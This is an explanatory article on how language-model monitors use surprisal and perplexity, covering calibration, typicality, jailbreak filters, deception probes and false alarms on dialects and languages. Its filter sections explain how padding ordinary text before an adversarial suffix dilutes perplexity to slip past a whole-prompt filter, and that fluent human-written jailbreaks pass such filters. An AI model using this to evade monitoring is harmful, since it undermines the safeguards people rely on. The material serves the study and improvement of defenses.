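# When Model Surprise Is Not Error in Likelihood-Based Monitoring

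## What is surprise in a language model, and how do monitoring tools use it?

Likelihood-based monitoring methods use probability to watch AI systems. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every piece of text it processes. A monitor can treat a low probability as a warning that a user is attacking the system, that an input is unlike anything the system can handle, or that an answer is false. Getting these probabilities takes little extra computation, and nobody has to collect examples of attacks or errors first. But probability measures how well a text fits what the model learned to predict, so it can be low for true and harmless text and high for text that is false or dangerous.

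Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that some monitors still use, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". At each step, the model uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program writes text by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it and repeating the step. Monitors use the model to score existing text, by looking up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

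### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what occurred:

surprisal(xₜ) = −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In the textbook's example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits and "that" has 3.64. "Surprise" here refers to this quantity, not a feeling. Katz (2026) makes the same point in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*.

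Entropy is the surprisal to expect on average before the next token is known. It weights the surprisal of each candidate w by that candidate's own probability:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

For the four candidates above, H is 1.75 bits. The surprisal of "all" would be a little below this expected value, while that of "that" would exceed it by almost two bits. Surprisal alone does not show how a token compares with expectation. If the next token is a digit and all ten digits are equally probable, each has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, nearly as much as "that", but the entropy is also 3.32 bits, so no digit would be unusual.

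A monitor usually wants one number for a whole text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Every further factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the text grows, and a long ordinary letter is far less probable than a short strange one. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging the surprisal over the n tokens and then taking the exponential:

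perplexity = 2^[(surprisal₁ + … + surprisalₙ) / n] = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 100 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally probable tokens. Some papers use natural logarithms, which changes the unit of surprisal but not the perplexity, provided the exponential has the same base as the logarithm.

Take a text of four tokens:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Share of total |
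|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.00 | 9.9% |
| Second | 0.2 | 2.32 | 22.9% |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 6.64 | 65.7% |

The total surprisal is 10.12 bits and the average is 2.53, which gives a perplexity of about 5.8. The fourth token contributes two thirds of the total, and without it the perplexity would be 2.2. Surprisal can be divided into shares like this because it adds up over tokens, whereas perplexity does not, as *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) points out. That paper still prefers the perplexity of single tokens, which is one divided by the probability, because it rises sharply when a token is very improbable. The four values here would be 2, 5, 1.1 and 100.

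If 36 more tokens of one bit each surround these four, the fourth token is as improbable as before, but the perplexity of the whole text drops to 2.2. One improbable token can therefore account for most of the average in a short text but have little effect on it in a long one, which is why some filters also score a text in short windows. The fourth token could be part of an attack or a correctly spelled rare surname, and perplexity doesn't distinguish between them.

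### Surprising to which model?

The surprisal of a text depends on the reference model, meaning the model whose probabilities the monitor uses. This need not be the model being monitored. Surprisal also depends on context. "Tokyo" is improbable after "The capital of France is" and highly probable after "The capital of Japan is", so a monitor that sees only part of a conversation may score a token quite differently from one that sees all of it.

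A dispute in psycholinguistics shows how much hangs on the choice of model. Surprisal theory holds that the effort a reader spends on a word rises in a straight line with the word's surprisal. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, objects that this predicts nothing until somebody fixes the model. Take any non-negative measure of difficulty, d, for each possible word w in a context, and build a model from it:

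q(w | context) = exp(−d(w | context)) / Z(context)

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the negative natural logarithm of both sides gives a surprisal under q of d + log Z, which is the difficulty score plus a constant within any one context. Under mild conditions, q is a valid language model. The theory therefore fits any pattern of reading times if we can choose the model after seeing them.

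Cotterell writes about readers, but the derivation does not require d to measure reading effort. If d is a score for harmfulness instead, the same steps yield a model under which harmful continuations are surprising, and reversing the score yields one under which they are expected. The claim that harmful text is surprising therefore can't be tested until it specifies a model, as in "Harmful text is surprising to GPT-2."

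The best available model of text is not necessarily the best for predicting how people read. Cotterell cites a series of experiments in which surprisal predicted reading times better as models grew, but only up to a point, after which models that fitted text more closely predicted reading times worse. (Other researchers attribute the decline to taking probabilities only from the network's final layer.) Whether a better predictor of text makes a better monitor also has to be measured for each use.

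*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested prompt filters on five chat models, using each model as its own reference model and setting each threshold by the same rule. On the same set of ordinary, harmless instructions, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.7% for Falcon-Instruct to 11.1% for Vicuna. Some of that spread comes from the thresholds, because the rule produced a different value for each model.

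The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is another source of variation. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "don't", which GPT-2 splits after the "n", a widely used linguistic convention splits before the "n", and a third scheme keeps whole. To see the effect on perplexity, suppose a word has a probability of 0.1. As a single token, it has a surprisal of 3.32 bits and a perplexity of 10. If it is split into two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the total surprisal is still 3.32 bits, but the average per token halves and the perplexity falls to 3.2. In a comparison of 19 models, *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that differences in tokenization shifted measured perplexity by up to 21.6%, so a threshold tuned for one model does not carry over to another.

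### Four kinds of tool

Prompt filters check what a user sends, usually for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. They look in particular for the adversarial suffix, a mostly unreadable string that an attacker finds with an optimisation program and appends to a request. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents one filter in use. For prompts of more than 20 words, the filter computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end with a large version of GPT-2, whatever model it protects. If either value exceeds 1,845.65, or about 10.9 bits per token, the filter treats the prompt as an attack. NVIDIA chose that threshold to catch 49 of 50 sample attacks with such strings. The same software offers another rule that divides the length of a prompt by its perplexity and flags high values. Unlike the first rule, it picks out long, predictable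 prompts, because jailbreaks in fluent prose tend to look like that.

Anomaly detectors apply the idea to any kind of data, including text, images and network traffic. Developers fit a model to normal examples and flag inputs to which it assigns a low likelihood. For continuous data, the likelihood is a probability density. The aim is to find out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Prompt filters and anomaly detectors overlap. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) computes the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2 and describes the result as a statistical anomaly detector for encoded or out-of-distribution inputs.

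A confidence check evaluates a model's own answer, normally with that same model as the reference model. The check uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or the entropy over the possible answers, and treats low probability or high entropy as a sign of likely error. Katz had models rate items on a scale and recorded the surprisal of every point on the scale, not only the most probable one. Entropy over the scale tended to separate ambiguous items from easy ones. Checks that need no token probabilities include having the model state its confidence in words and sampling several answers to test whether they agree.

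Probes fit only loosely among these tools because they do not compute a likelihood. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes while it processes text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which researchers feed in a factual statement as if it were the model's reply, once under an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once under an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations at one layer and fit a logistic regression to tell the two instructions apart. They leave out the statement's last five tokens, so the classifier works on fragments such as "The blue whale is the", which are not yet true or false.

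A probe may still track likelihood if likelihood correlates with the probe's target in the training data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that, among simple statements placing a city in a country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, assigned to the statement. A classifier trained only on those statements could do well by detecting whatever in the activations marks probable text. For statements containing "not", the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gave France the highest probability of any country. The recipe with two instructions avoids the crudest form of this problem by keeping the words of the reply the same, although the instruction can change how probable those words are.

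### Four combinations and the error rates

Surprise and badness are separate properties, so there are four ways to combine them:

| | Bad (harmful or wrong) | Good (harmless and correct) |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | Correct alarm: a request with an unreadable adversarial suffix | False alarm: a rare surname, correctly spelled |
| **Unsurprising** | Miss: a harmful request in plain English | Correct silence: an everyday question |

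A monitor that flags text whenever surprisal is high is right in the top left and bottom right cells and wrong in the other two. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Jain and colleagues deliberately accepted the errors in the bottom left cell. They wanted to catch the suffix, so they set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, which let all of those requests pass.

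The usual error rates are ratios between these cells. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, and a monitor flags 90 of the attacks and 99 of the 9,900 harmless prompts.

- Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are right: 90 out of 189, or 48%.

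So a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% can be wrong in more than half of its alarms. Precision depends on the base rate, how common bad cases are in the traffic. If half of the 10,000 prompts were attacks, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 99%.

All three numbers hold for one threshold only. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the detector ranks cases backwards more often than not. Natarajan and colleagues measured 0.374 for a standard deception probe on one set of lies told under pressure. Google's *ROC and AUC*, a teaching page for developers, warns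 that the measure is suited to data where good and bad cases are roughly balanced. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so the monitor in the example would have the same AUROC whether attacks made up 1% of the prompts or half of them.

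## Why are correct and harmless texts often improbable?

Correct and harmless text can have high surprisal because the writer had many options, because rare things happen at their expected rate, because the reference model learned too little about the subject, or because the text contains new information. Better training reduces only the surprisal caused by what the model failed to learn. The rest would remain even if the model's probabilities exactly matched how often each continuation occurs.

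### Many good continuations share the probability

The probabilities of all candidate tokens sum to 1, so continuations that would serve equally well must share that total. If N continuations are equally probable, each has a probability of 1/N and a surprisal of log₂ N bits, which is one bit for two options and about ten bits for a thousand. If a story introduces a character and any of 2,000 first names would do equally well, the name the author picks has a surprisal of about 11 bits. That is slightly above the per-token average at which NVIDIA's filter reports an attack, although there is nothing wrong with the name.

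Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many options a model has at a typical step. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the entropy per token in text that the model writes itself. One open model had a branching factor of 4.05 when writing short stories, before its developers tuned it to act as an assistant. At that rate there are more than 10⁶⁰ possible openings of 100 tokens, and a typical one has a probability below one in 10⁶⁰. The real number of openings is higher, because the researchers cut off roughly the least probable tenth of the distribution at each step before measuring.

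Training on example conversations narrowed the same model's choice to 2.35, and further training on human preferences narrowed it to about 2.17. But tuning a chat model doesn't reduce the number of ways people can phrase a request to it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of what models wrote and raised their average surprisal on human-written text. The tests used encyclopedia articles, stories and code, not prompts. If the result also holds for prompts, a filter that uses a chat model as its own reference model, as Jain and colleagues did, will assign higher surprisal to ordinary human writing than the untuned version of that model would.

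### Calibration requires surprises

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so events to which it gives a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, about ten of them should be wet. If all 100 stay dry, the forecasts were probably too high. Similarly, if tokens with a probability of 1% never appeared, the model's probabilities would be wrong.

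Training pushes models towards calibration because it minimises average surprisal. Suppose a certain word follows in 1% of similar contexts, but the model gives it only 0.1%. The average surprisal on the question of whether the word follows is then

0.01 × 9.97 + 0.99 × 0.0014 = 0.101 bits.

Raising the probability to 1% lowers the average to 0.081 bits, and no other value does better. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this reasoning to whole answers. If a model gives 70% probability to its top answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability elsewhere would reduce its training loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is possible. They assume that training finds the easy improvements, which is plausible, and cite as evidence that base models, which have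 had no tuning after their initial training on text, are typically calibrated for the next token.

In experiments on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably so. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work had tested tuned models only in the chat format, which leaves open how much of the miscalibration comes from the format. How often a model produces a statement is also a different quantity from how likely the statement is to be true, and training on text calibrates the model to what people write. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) observes that a model with 60% confidence in an answer will be right most often if it gives that answer every time, not 60% of the time.

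A monitor would encounter surprising tokens even if its model were perfectly calibrated. At each step, call the least probable candidates that together hold 1% of the probability the tail. If a perfect model writes 500 tokens, it will draw an average of 500 × 0.01 = 5 from the tail. The chance that it draws none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance that it draws at least one is about 99.3%. These figures hold even if the tokens depend on one another, as long as the tail holds 1% at every step, whatever came before.

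A token in the tail has a surprisal of at least 6.6 bits, and usually far more, because many tokens share that 1%. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens in which thousands have probabilities between one in a million and one in ten thousand, or surprisals of 13 to 20 bits. A monitor that flagged any text containing a tail token would flag 99.3% of these texts, even though a perfect model generated all of them. Shrinking the tail to 0.01% reduces the share to 4.9%, but with that smaller tail the monitor would still flag 99.3% of texts of 50,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

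### The most probable text is not the one to expect

Averaging over many tokens removes the problem of the single rare token but leaves open what average a normal text should have. A higher probability does not always make a text more normal, and the same is true even of a series of coin tosses.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and tails 3.32 bits. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss.

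| Result | Surprisal of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 15.2 bits | 1 | 0.003% |
| 95 heads | 31.0 bits | 75 million | 3.4% |
| 90 heads | 46.9 bits | 17 trillion | 13.2% |
| 85 heads | 62.7 bits | 253 quadrillion | 3.3% |

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a run of 100 heads is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 100 tosses with 90 heads. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with 90 heads, so getting exactly 90 heads in some order is about 5,000 times as likely as getting 100. Anyone who tosses this coin 100 times should therefore expect a sequence with a surprisal of about 47 bits and be suspicious of one with about 15 bits.

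The figure of 46.9 bits is 100 times the entropy of a single toss, which is 0.469 bits. Sequences whose average surprisal lies close to the entropy form the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the standard definition. A sequence of N symbols belongs to the set if

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H + ε

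where H is the entropy per symbol and ε a small margin. For long enough sequences, the typical set holds more than 1 − ε of all the probability. The sequence of 100 heads averages 0.152 bits per toss and lies outside the set for any small margin, although no sequence is more probable. The same thing happens with continuous data. The density of a bell curve in d dimensions is highest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d standard deviations from it. If the centre is a plain grey image, a program that draws samples from the curve will practically never produce anything like plain grey.

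Each token in a text changes the odds for the next, unlike independent coin tosses. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of the result that allows for this dependence. Whatever the earlier tokens were, the expected surprisal of the next token a model samples equals the entropy at that step. Individual tokens fall above or below the entropy, but these differences average out over a long text, so the average surprisal approaches the average entropy. If surprisal varies around the entropy with a standard deviation of 3 bits at every step, the average over 900 tokens varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. A long text that a model wrote by sampling from its own probabilities therefore has a predictable amount of surprisal, and falling far below that amount is as unusual as going far above it.

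In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in human writing, although human writing need not follow a theorem about machine output. They generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with another small model of the time, using several methods of choosing tokens, and had people rate these alongside human-written texts. The surprisal of the human stories and of the best-rated machine stories clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to be too probable. The paper also cites an extreme case from machine translation, where the most probable output is often an empty text.

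### Ignorance and variety

So far the model's probabilities have been correct. Real reference models have gaps, such as a language they rarely met in training, a technical field or an unusual file format. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use a standard identity that separates this cause from the others. If texts come from a source Q and a model P scores them, then

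average surprisal = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P).

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, which measures how varied its output really is. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal caused by the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match.

Surprisal can come from variety in the text or from the model's ignorance. If the digits of an invoice number are random and the model gives each of the ten options 10%, each digit has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, all due to variety. Now suppose an obscure file format always has the same word in a certain place, but the model gives that word only 10% because it saw few such files in training. The surprisal is again 3.32 bits, all due to ignorance. More training data would remove the surprisal in the second case but would not change it in the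 first. A monitor that records only the total of 3.32 bits cannot determine how much comes from each source.

Researchers call the two parts epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) and aleatoric uncertainty (variety). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no amount of data allows a better prediction than 50%.

Developers of the strongest models face the same problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported how well the company's base models predict text. The measurements are average surprisals, in natural-log units, on code that the models had not seen in training (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Yang Liang (2026), in the Chinese-language *OpenAI Discloses Internal Data on Model "Perplexity"*, gives values of about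 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for recent models that solve long-open problems in mathematics. A surprisal of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1, roughly a choice between two equally likely options at every token. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 must be a reduction in ignorance, because the text stayed the same. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.76 is ignorance, because the entropy of the text is unknown.

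Computing the model's entropy at each step doesn't solve the problem, because a model may spread its probability for either reason. Comparing several models can help. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which θ stands for the parameters of a model that might be the right one:

H(y | x) = H(y | x, θ) + I(y ; θ)

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction for y, given the input x. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, and the second measures how much they disagree. Suppose two models predict yes or no. If both assign 50% to each answer, the averaged prediction and each model have an entropy of one bit, and the disagreement is zero, so all the uncertainty comes from variety in y. If one model assigns 100% to yes and the other 100% to no, the averaged prediction is still 50% and its entropy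 is still one bit. But each model alone has zero entropy, so the whole bit comes from disagreement, which reflects ignorance about y.

A method that takes less compute needs only one additional model. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) takes tokens about which a small model is uncertain and runs the same text through a large one. The method attributes the small model's uncertainty to ignorance if the large model is confident, and to variety if the large model is also uncertain. The attribution to variety will sometimes be wrong, since both models may lack the same knowledge. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) found that both kinds of uncertainty differ greatly from token to token, with ignorance correlating more with surprisal and variety more with entropy. This gives some support to comparing surprisal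 with entropy, but a correlation across many tokens does not identify the cause of any single surprise.

More training data only slowly lowers the chance that the next item is new to a language model, because language has a long tail of rare items. Cao and colleagues use a simplified model in which the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α. In a sample of m items, the share that appears exactly once shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). I. J. Good showed in 1953 that this share also estimates the chance that the next item is not in the sample. Cao and colleagues measured an α of 1.114 for a collection of stories, so ten times as much data lowers that chance by only about a fifth. For code, with an α of 1.5, the chance falls by more than half. Correctly spelled surnames, place names and technical terms will therefore keep getting low probabilities for a long time, especially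 from an old, small reference model such as GPT-2.

### New information and Bayes' rule

People mostly write to tell readers something they could not have predicted. In information theory, the information in a message is its surprisal, so a message that a model predicts with certainty carries no information for that model. A winning lottery number of five random digits printed in a newspaper has a surprisal of 16.6 bits, and training the model on older newspapers cannot lower that.

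Unexpected news also makes the text after it less predictable. Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partly finished plan, followed by a message about what had happened. The branching factor of the next step was higher when the message reported an event that spoiled part of the plan than when everything had gone as expected. The effect was smaller in heavily tuned models.

The lottery number also shows when surprise is evidence of error and when it isn't. If the newspaper had misprinted the number, the wrong digits would have had a surprisal of 16.6 bits too. Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a probability, puts this in general form. In terms of odds:

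P(bad | surprising) / P(good | surprising) = [P(surprising | bad) / P(surprising | good)] × [P(bad) / P(good)]

The last factor is the odds that the text is bad before anyone looks at its surprisal. The factor in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often bad text is surprising than good text. For a monitor, this is recall divided by the false positive rate. Surprise is evidence of error only if this ratio is above 1.

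Suppose one text in ten is bad. If 60% of bad texts and 20% of good texts are surprising, the probability that a surprising text is bad rises from 10% to 25%. If 20% of both are surprising, it stays at 10%. If only 10% of bad texts and 20% of good texts are surprising, it drops to about 5%, so a surprising text is less likely to be bad than an average one.

The rule also shows that a raw surprisal score lacks the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is P(x | bad) / P(x | good) for a text x. A reference model trained on ordinary text estimates at best the denominator. A rare surname makes the denominator small, but attackers and people who make mistakes mention rare surnames about as rarely as everyone else, so the numerator is about as small and the ratio stays near 1.

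Surprise works best as a warning when bad text comes from a process whose output ordinary writing rarely resembles. If an attack program picks 20 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, each token has a surprisal of 15.6 bits under that program. If their surprisal under GPT-2 averages 20 bits, each token favours the program over ordinary writing by 4.4 bits on average. Together, the 20 tokens favour it by 88 bits, a factor of about 3 × 10²⁶. That much evidence would outweigh almost any prior belief that attacks are rare.

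GPT-2's probabilities don't describe everything harmless users send, because some of them paste in access keys or encoded files. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 contains a random string, then P(surprising | good) is at least 0.001 and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, however low a probability GPT-2 assigns to the string. A ratio of 1,000 is still strong evidence of an attack, but the fraction of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare attacks are.

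Grammatical mistakes can also be improbable, because practised writers make few of them. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) uses a syntactic error as its example of a stretch of text with near-zero probability, and notes that very predictable words later in the sentence do not make up for it. An average over the sentence might still hide the error.

For factual answers, probability tracks correctness best when a calibrated model answers a multiple-choice question. Only one option is right, and a single letter expresses it, so the correct answer doesn't share probability with other good answers. If the model gives option C a probability of 4%, C is wrong in 96% of such cases. Open questions lack this advantage because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of the same correct answer.

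## Which prompts do perplexity filters flag, and which attacks do they miss?

Perplexity filters work best against the unreadable suffixes that attackers generate with optimisation programs. Jailbreaks in readable prose mostly pass, because they are about as predictable as ordinary messages. The filters also flag some harmless prompts, especially those that are very short or misspelled, or that contain code, mathematics or certain languages.

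### Dilution and windows

The plain filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and flags the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1,000, for example, allows an average surprisal of about 10 bits per token. Because perplexity depends on the average across all tokens, putting ordinary text before an adversarial suffix lowers the prompt's perplexity.

Suppose an attacker's requests average 14.5 tokens and have a perplexity of 10, and the attacker adds a suffix of 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. To combine the two parts, average their logarithms, weighted by the number of tokens:

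log₁₀(perplexity) = (14.5 × 1 + 28 × 4.398) / 42.5 = 3.239

The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,700, which exceeds the threshold. Now put 1,000 tokens of ordinary text in front of the same suffix:

log₁₀(perplexity) = (1,000 × 1 + 28 × 4.398) / 1,028 = 1.093

The perplexity drops to about 12, slightly above the 10 of the ordinary text alone. Far less padding would get past the filter, since 20 tokens of ordinary text before the suffix are enough to bring the perplexity below 1,000.

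The windowed filter avoids this problem. Jain and colleagues split each prompt into ten-token chunks and flagged the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeded a threshold. A chunk inside the suffix keeps its perplexity of around 25,000, however much ordinary text surrounds it. This is cruder than classifying each token separately or subtracting the entropy from each token's surprisal, but it is easy to compute. On five chat models, at most 1% of suffix attacks passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. The plain filter did so well partly because the requests before the suffixes were short.

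Checking many windows gives a harmless prompt more chances to trigger an alarm. If each window has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 100 windows has a 9.5% chance of an alarm. Jain and colleagues measured false alarms on AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 everyday instructions. Averaged over the five models, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of the instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rates ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the reference model to 16% with Guanaco. With two of the five models, the windowed filter flagged slightly fewer instructions than the plain one, which is possible because each filter had its own threshold.

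### Adding the length of the prompt

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, kept a single perplexity for the whole prompt but combined it with the prompt's length. They used GPT-2 as the reference model and collected three groups of prompts:

- 1,407 machine-made attacks, each a harmful request with a suffix
- 79 jailbreaks written by people, which had circulated online as ways around GPT-4's safeguards
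- about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven datasets

Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, so no single perplexity threshold could separate the two groups. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, whereas a request with an attack suffix is always fairly long. A filter can therefore flag only prompts that have high perplexity and are long enough to contain a suffix.

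Instead of writing such a rule by hand, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on the two numbers. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which asks a few yes-or-no questions about the perplexity and the length. They compared it with plain thresholds using the F₂ score:

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

This score weights a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. A perfect detector would score 100%.

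| Method | F₂, all attacks | F₂, machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

On the test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. If those counts are right, the F₂ scores imply one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts. But the classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks.

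The classifier could miss every human-written attack and still have an F₂ score of 94.2%, because those made up only 6% of the attacks in the test. If half of the attacks had been human-written, that same classifier would have had a recall of about 49%. The F₂ score therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers collected. Taking prompt length into account can keep the classifier from flagging a short prompt just because its text is improbable, but it doesn't help detect attacks written in predictable text.

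Unreadable text isn't always improbable. The attack program starts from a placeholder of 20 exclamation marks and replaces them step by step. Prompts that still had the placeholder scored below 18, because after a few exclamation marks GPT-2 assigns a high probability to another one. Alon and Kamfonas did not count these prompts as attacks, since the placeholder does not get past a model's safeguards.

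### Which harmless prompts score high?

Alon and Kamfonas found that harmless prompts with high perplexity were mostly single words and short phrases from conversations. Perplexity was especially high when these contained foreign words, mathematical expressions, program code, spelling mistakes or unusual symbols.

Short prompts score high because the model has little context for their first words, and those words make up a larger share of the average. Suppose the first token of a prompt has a surprisal of 12 bits and every later token has 4. A two-token prompt averages 8 bits, which gives a perplexity of 256. A 40-token prompt averages 4.2 bits, which gives a perplexity of about 18, even though its later tokens are no more predictable.

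One-word prompts such as "Yes", "Continue" and "389" got no perplexity score. The program scored each token given the ones before it, so it had nothing to average for a prompt of one token. These replies make sense in a conversation, where "389" might answer a question about the number of pages in a book. A filter that included the previous messages as context could score them, and would probably give many of them ordinary scores.

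Dialect also affects perplexity. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used a range of current open models to compare the perplexity of texts that have the same meaning but differ in form. The figures below are typical perplexity ratios relative to the Standard American English version.

| Version of the text | Perplexity relative to Standard American English |
|---|---|
| Singapore English | 4.9 times |
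| Indian English | 4.0 times |
| 5% of letters missing | 3.5 times |
| African American English | 3.1 times |
| Appalachian English | 2.1 times |
| Chicano English | 1.5 times |

A rule-based program produced these dialect versions, and it may have used more dialect features per sentence than people do. But Yang also compared tweets written in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in Standard American English, and the ratio was nearly as high, at 2.9.

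Yang did not run a filter on these texts. The effect on false alarms would depend on the threshold and on how predictable the standard version was. A prompt with a perplexity of 50 would rise to 245 if multiplied by 4.9, still below a threshold of 1,000. A shorter prompt that starts at 250 would reach about 1,200 in Singapore English and trigger an alarm. Speakers of these dialects would therefore probably see more false alarms on short messages than on long ones.

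Languages other than English can have the same problem, as Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found with a simpler kind of filter. Their reference model is a table of word pairs (strictly, pairs of tokens). They counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of about a trillion tokens, made up of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. The probability of token w after token v is

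P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

where C is the number of times the token or pair occurs in the collection. They add one to the count of every pair so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. Looking up these counts takes much less computation than running a neural network, and a developer can see exactly which pairs caused an alarm. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse, because most long sequences never occur in the collection, even when they are perfectly good English.

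The filter examines every run of eight tokens and flags the prompt if the perplexity of any run exceeds 38,276, or about 15 bits per token. The researchers chose this threshold so that 99.9% of runs from real text would pass. They then checked complete prompts from a separate collection of instructions, and again about 99.9% passed. (The paper calls this figure a true positive rate, but it refers to real text that passes, not to attacks that the filter catches.)

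The researchers also translated 300 plainly worded harmful requests into twelve languages:

| Language | Requests flagged |
|---|---|
| English (original) | 0.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 0% |

These requests are harmful, but almost all of the English originals passed, so the language, not the content, triggers the alarms. A harmless question in Finnish would probably trigger the filter about as often.

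Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Russian requests almost never triggered the filter, probably partly because of the tokenizer. A tokenizer with few entries for a script cuts the text into very small pieces, which are easy to predict because they follow one another in a limited number of common patterns. Yang found something similar with neural models. Translating a text from English into Khmer reduced its perplexity to about a quarter, and translating it into Hindi reduced it to less than half. A filter with one threshold for all languages can therefore flag most Finnish prompts, while a suffix can raise the perplexity of a Khmer prompt much further before the filter flags it.

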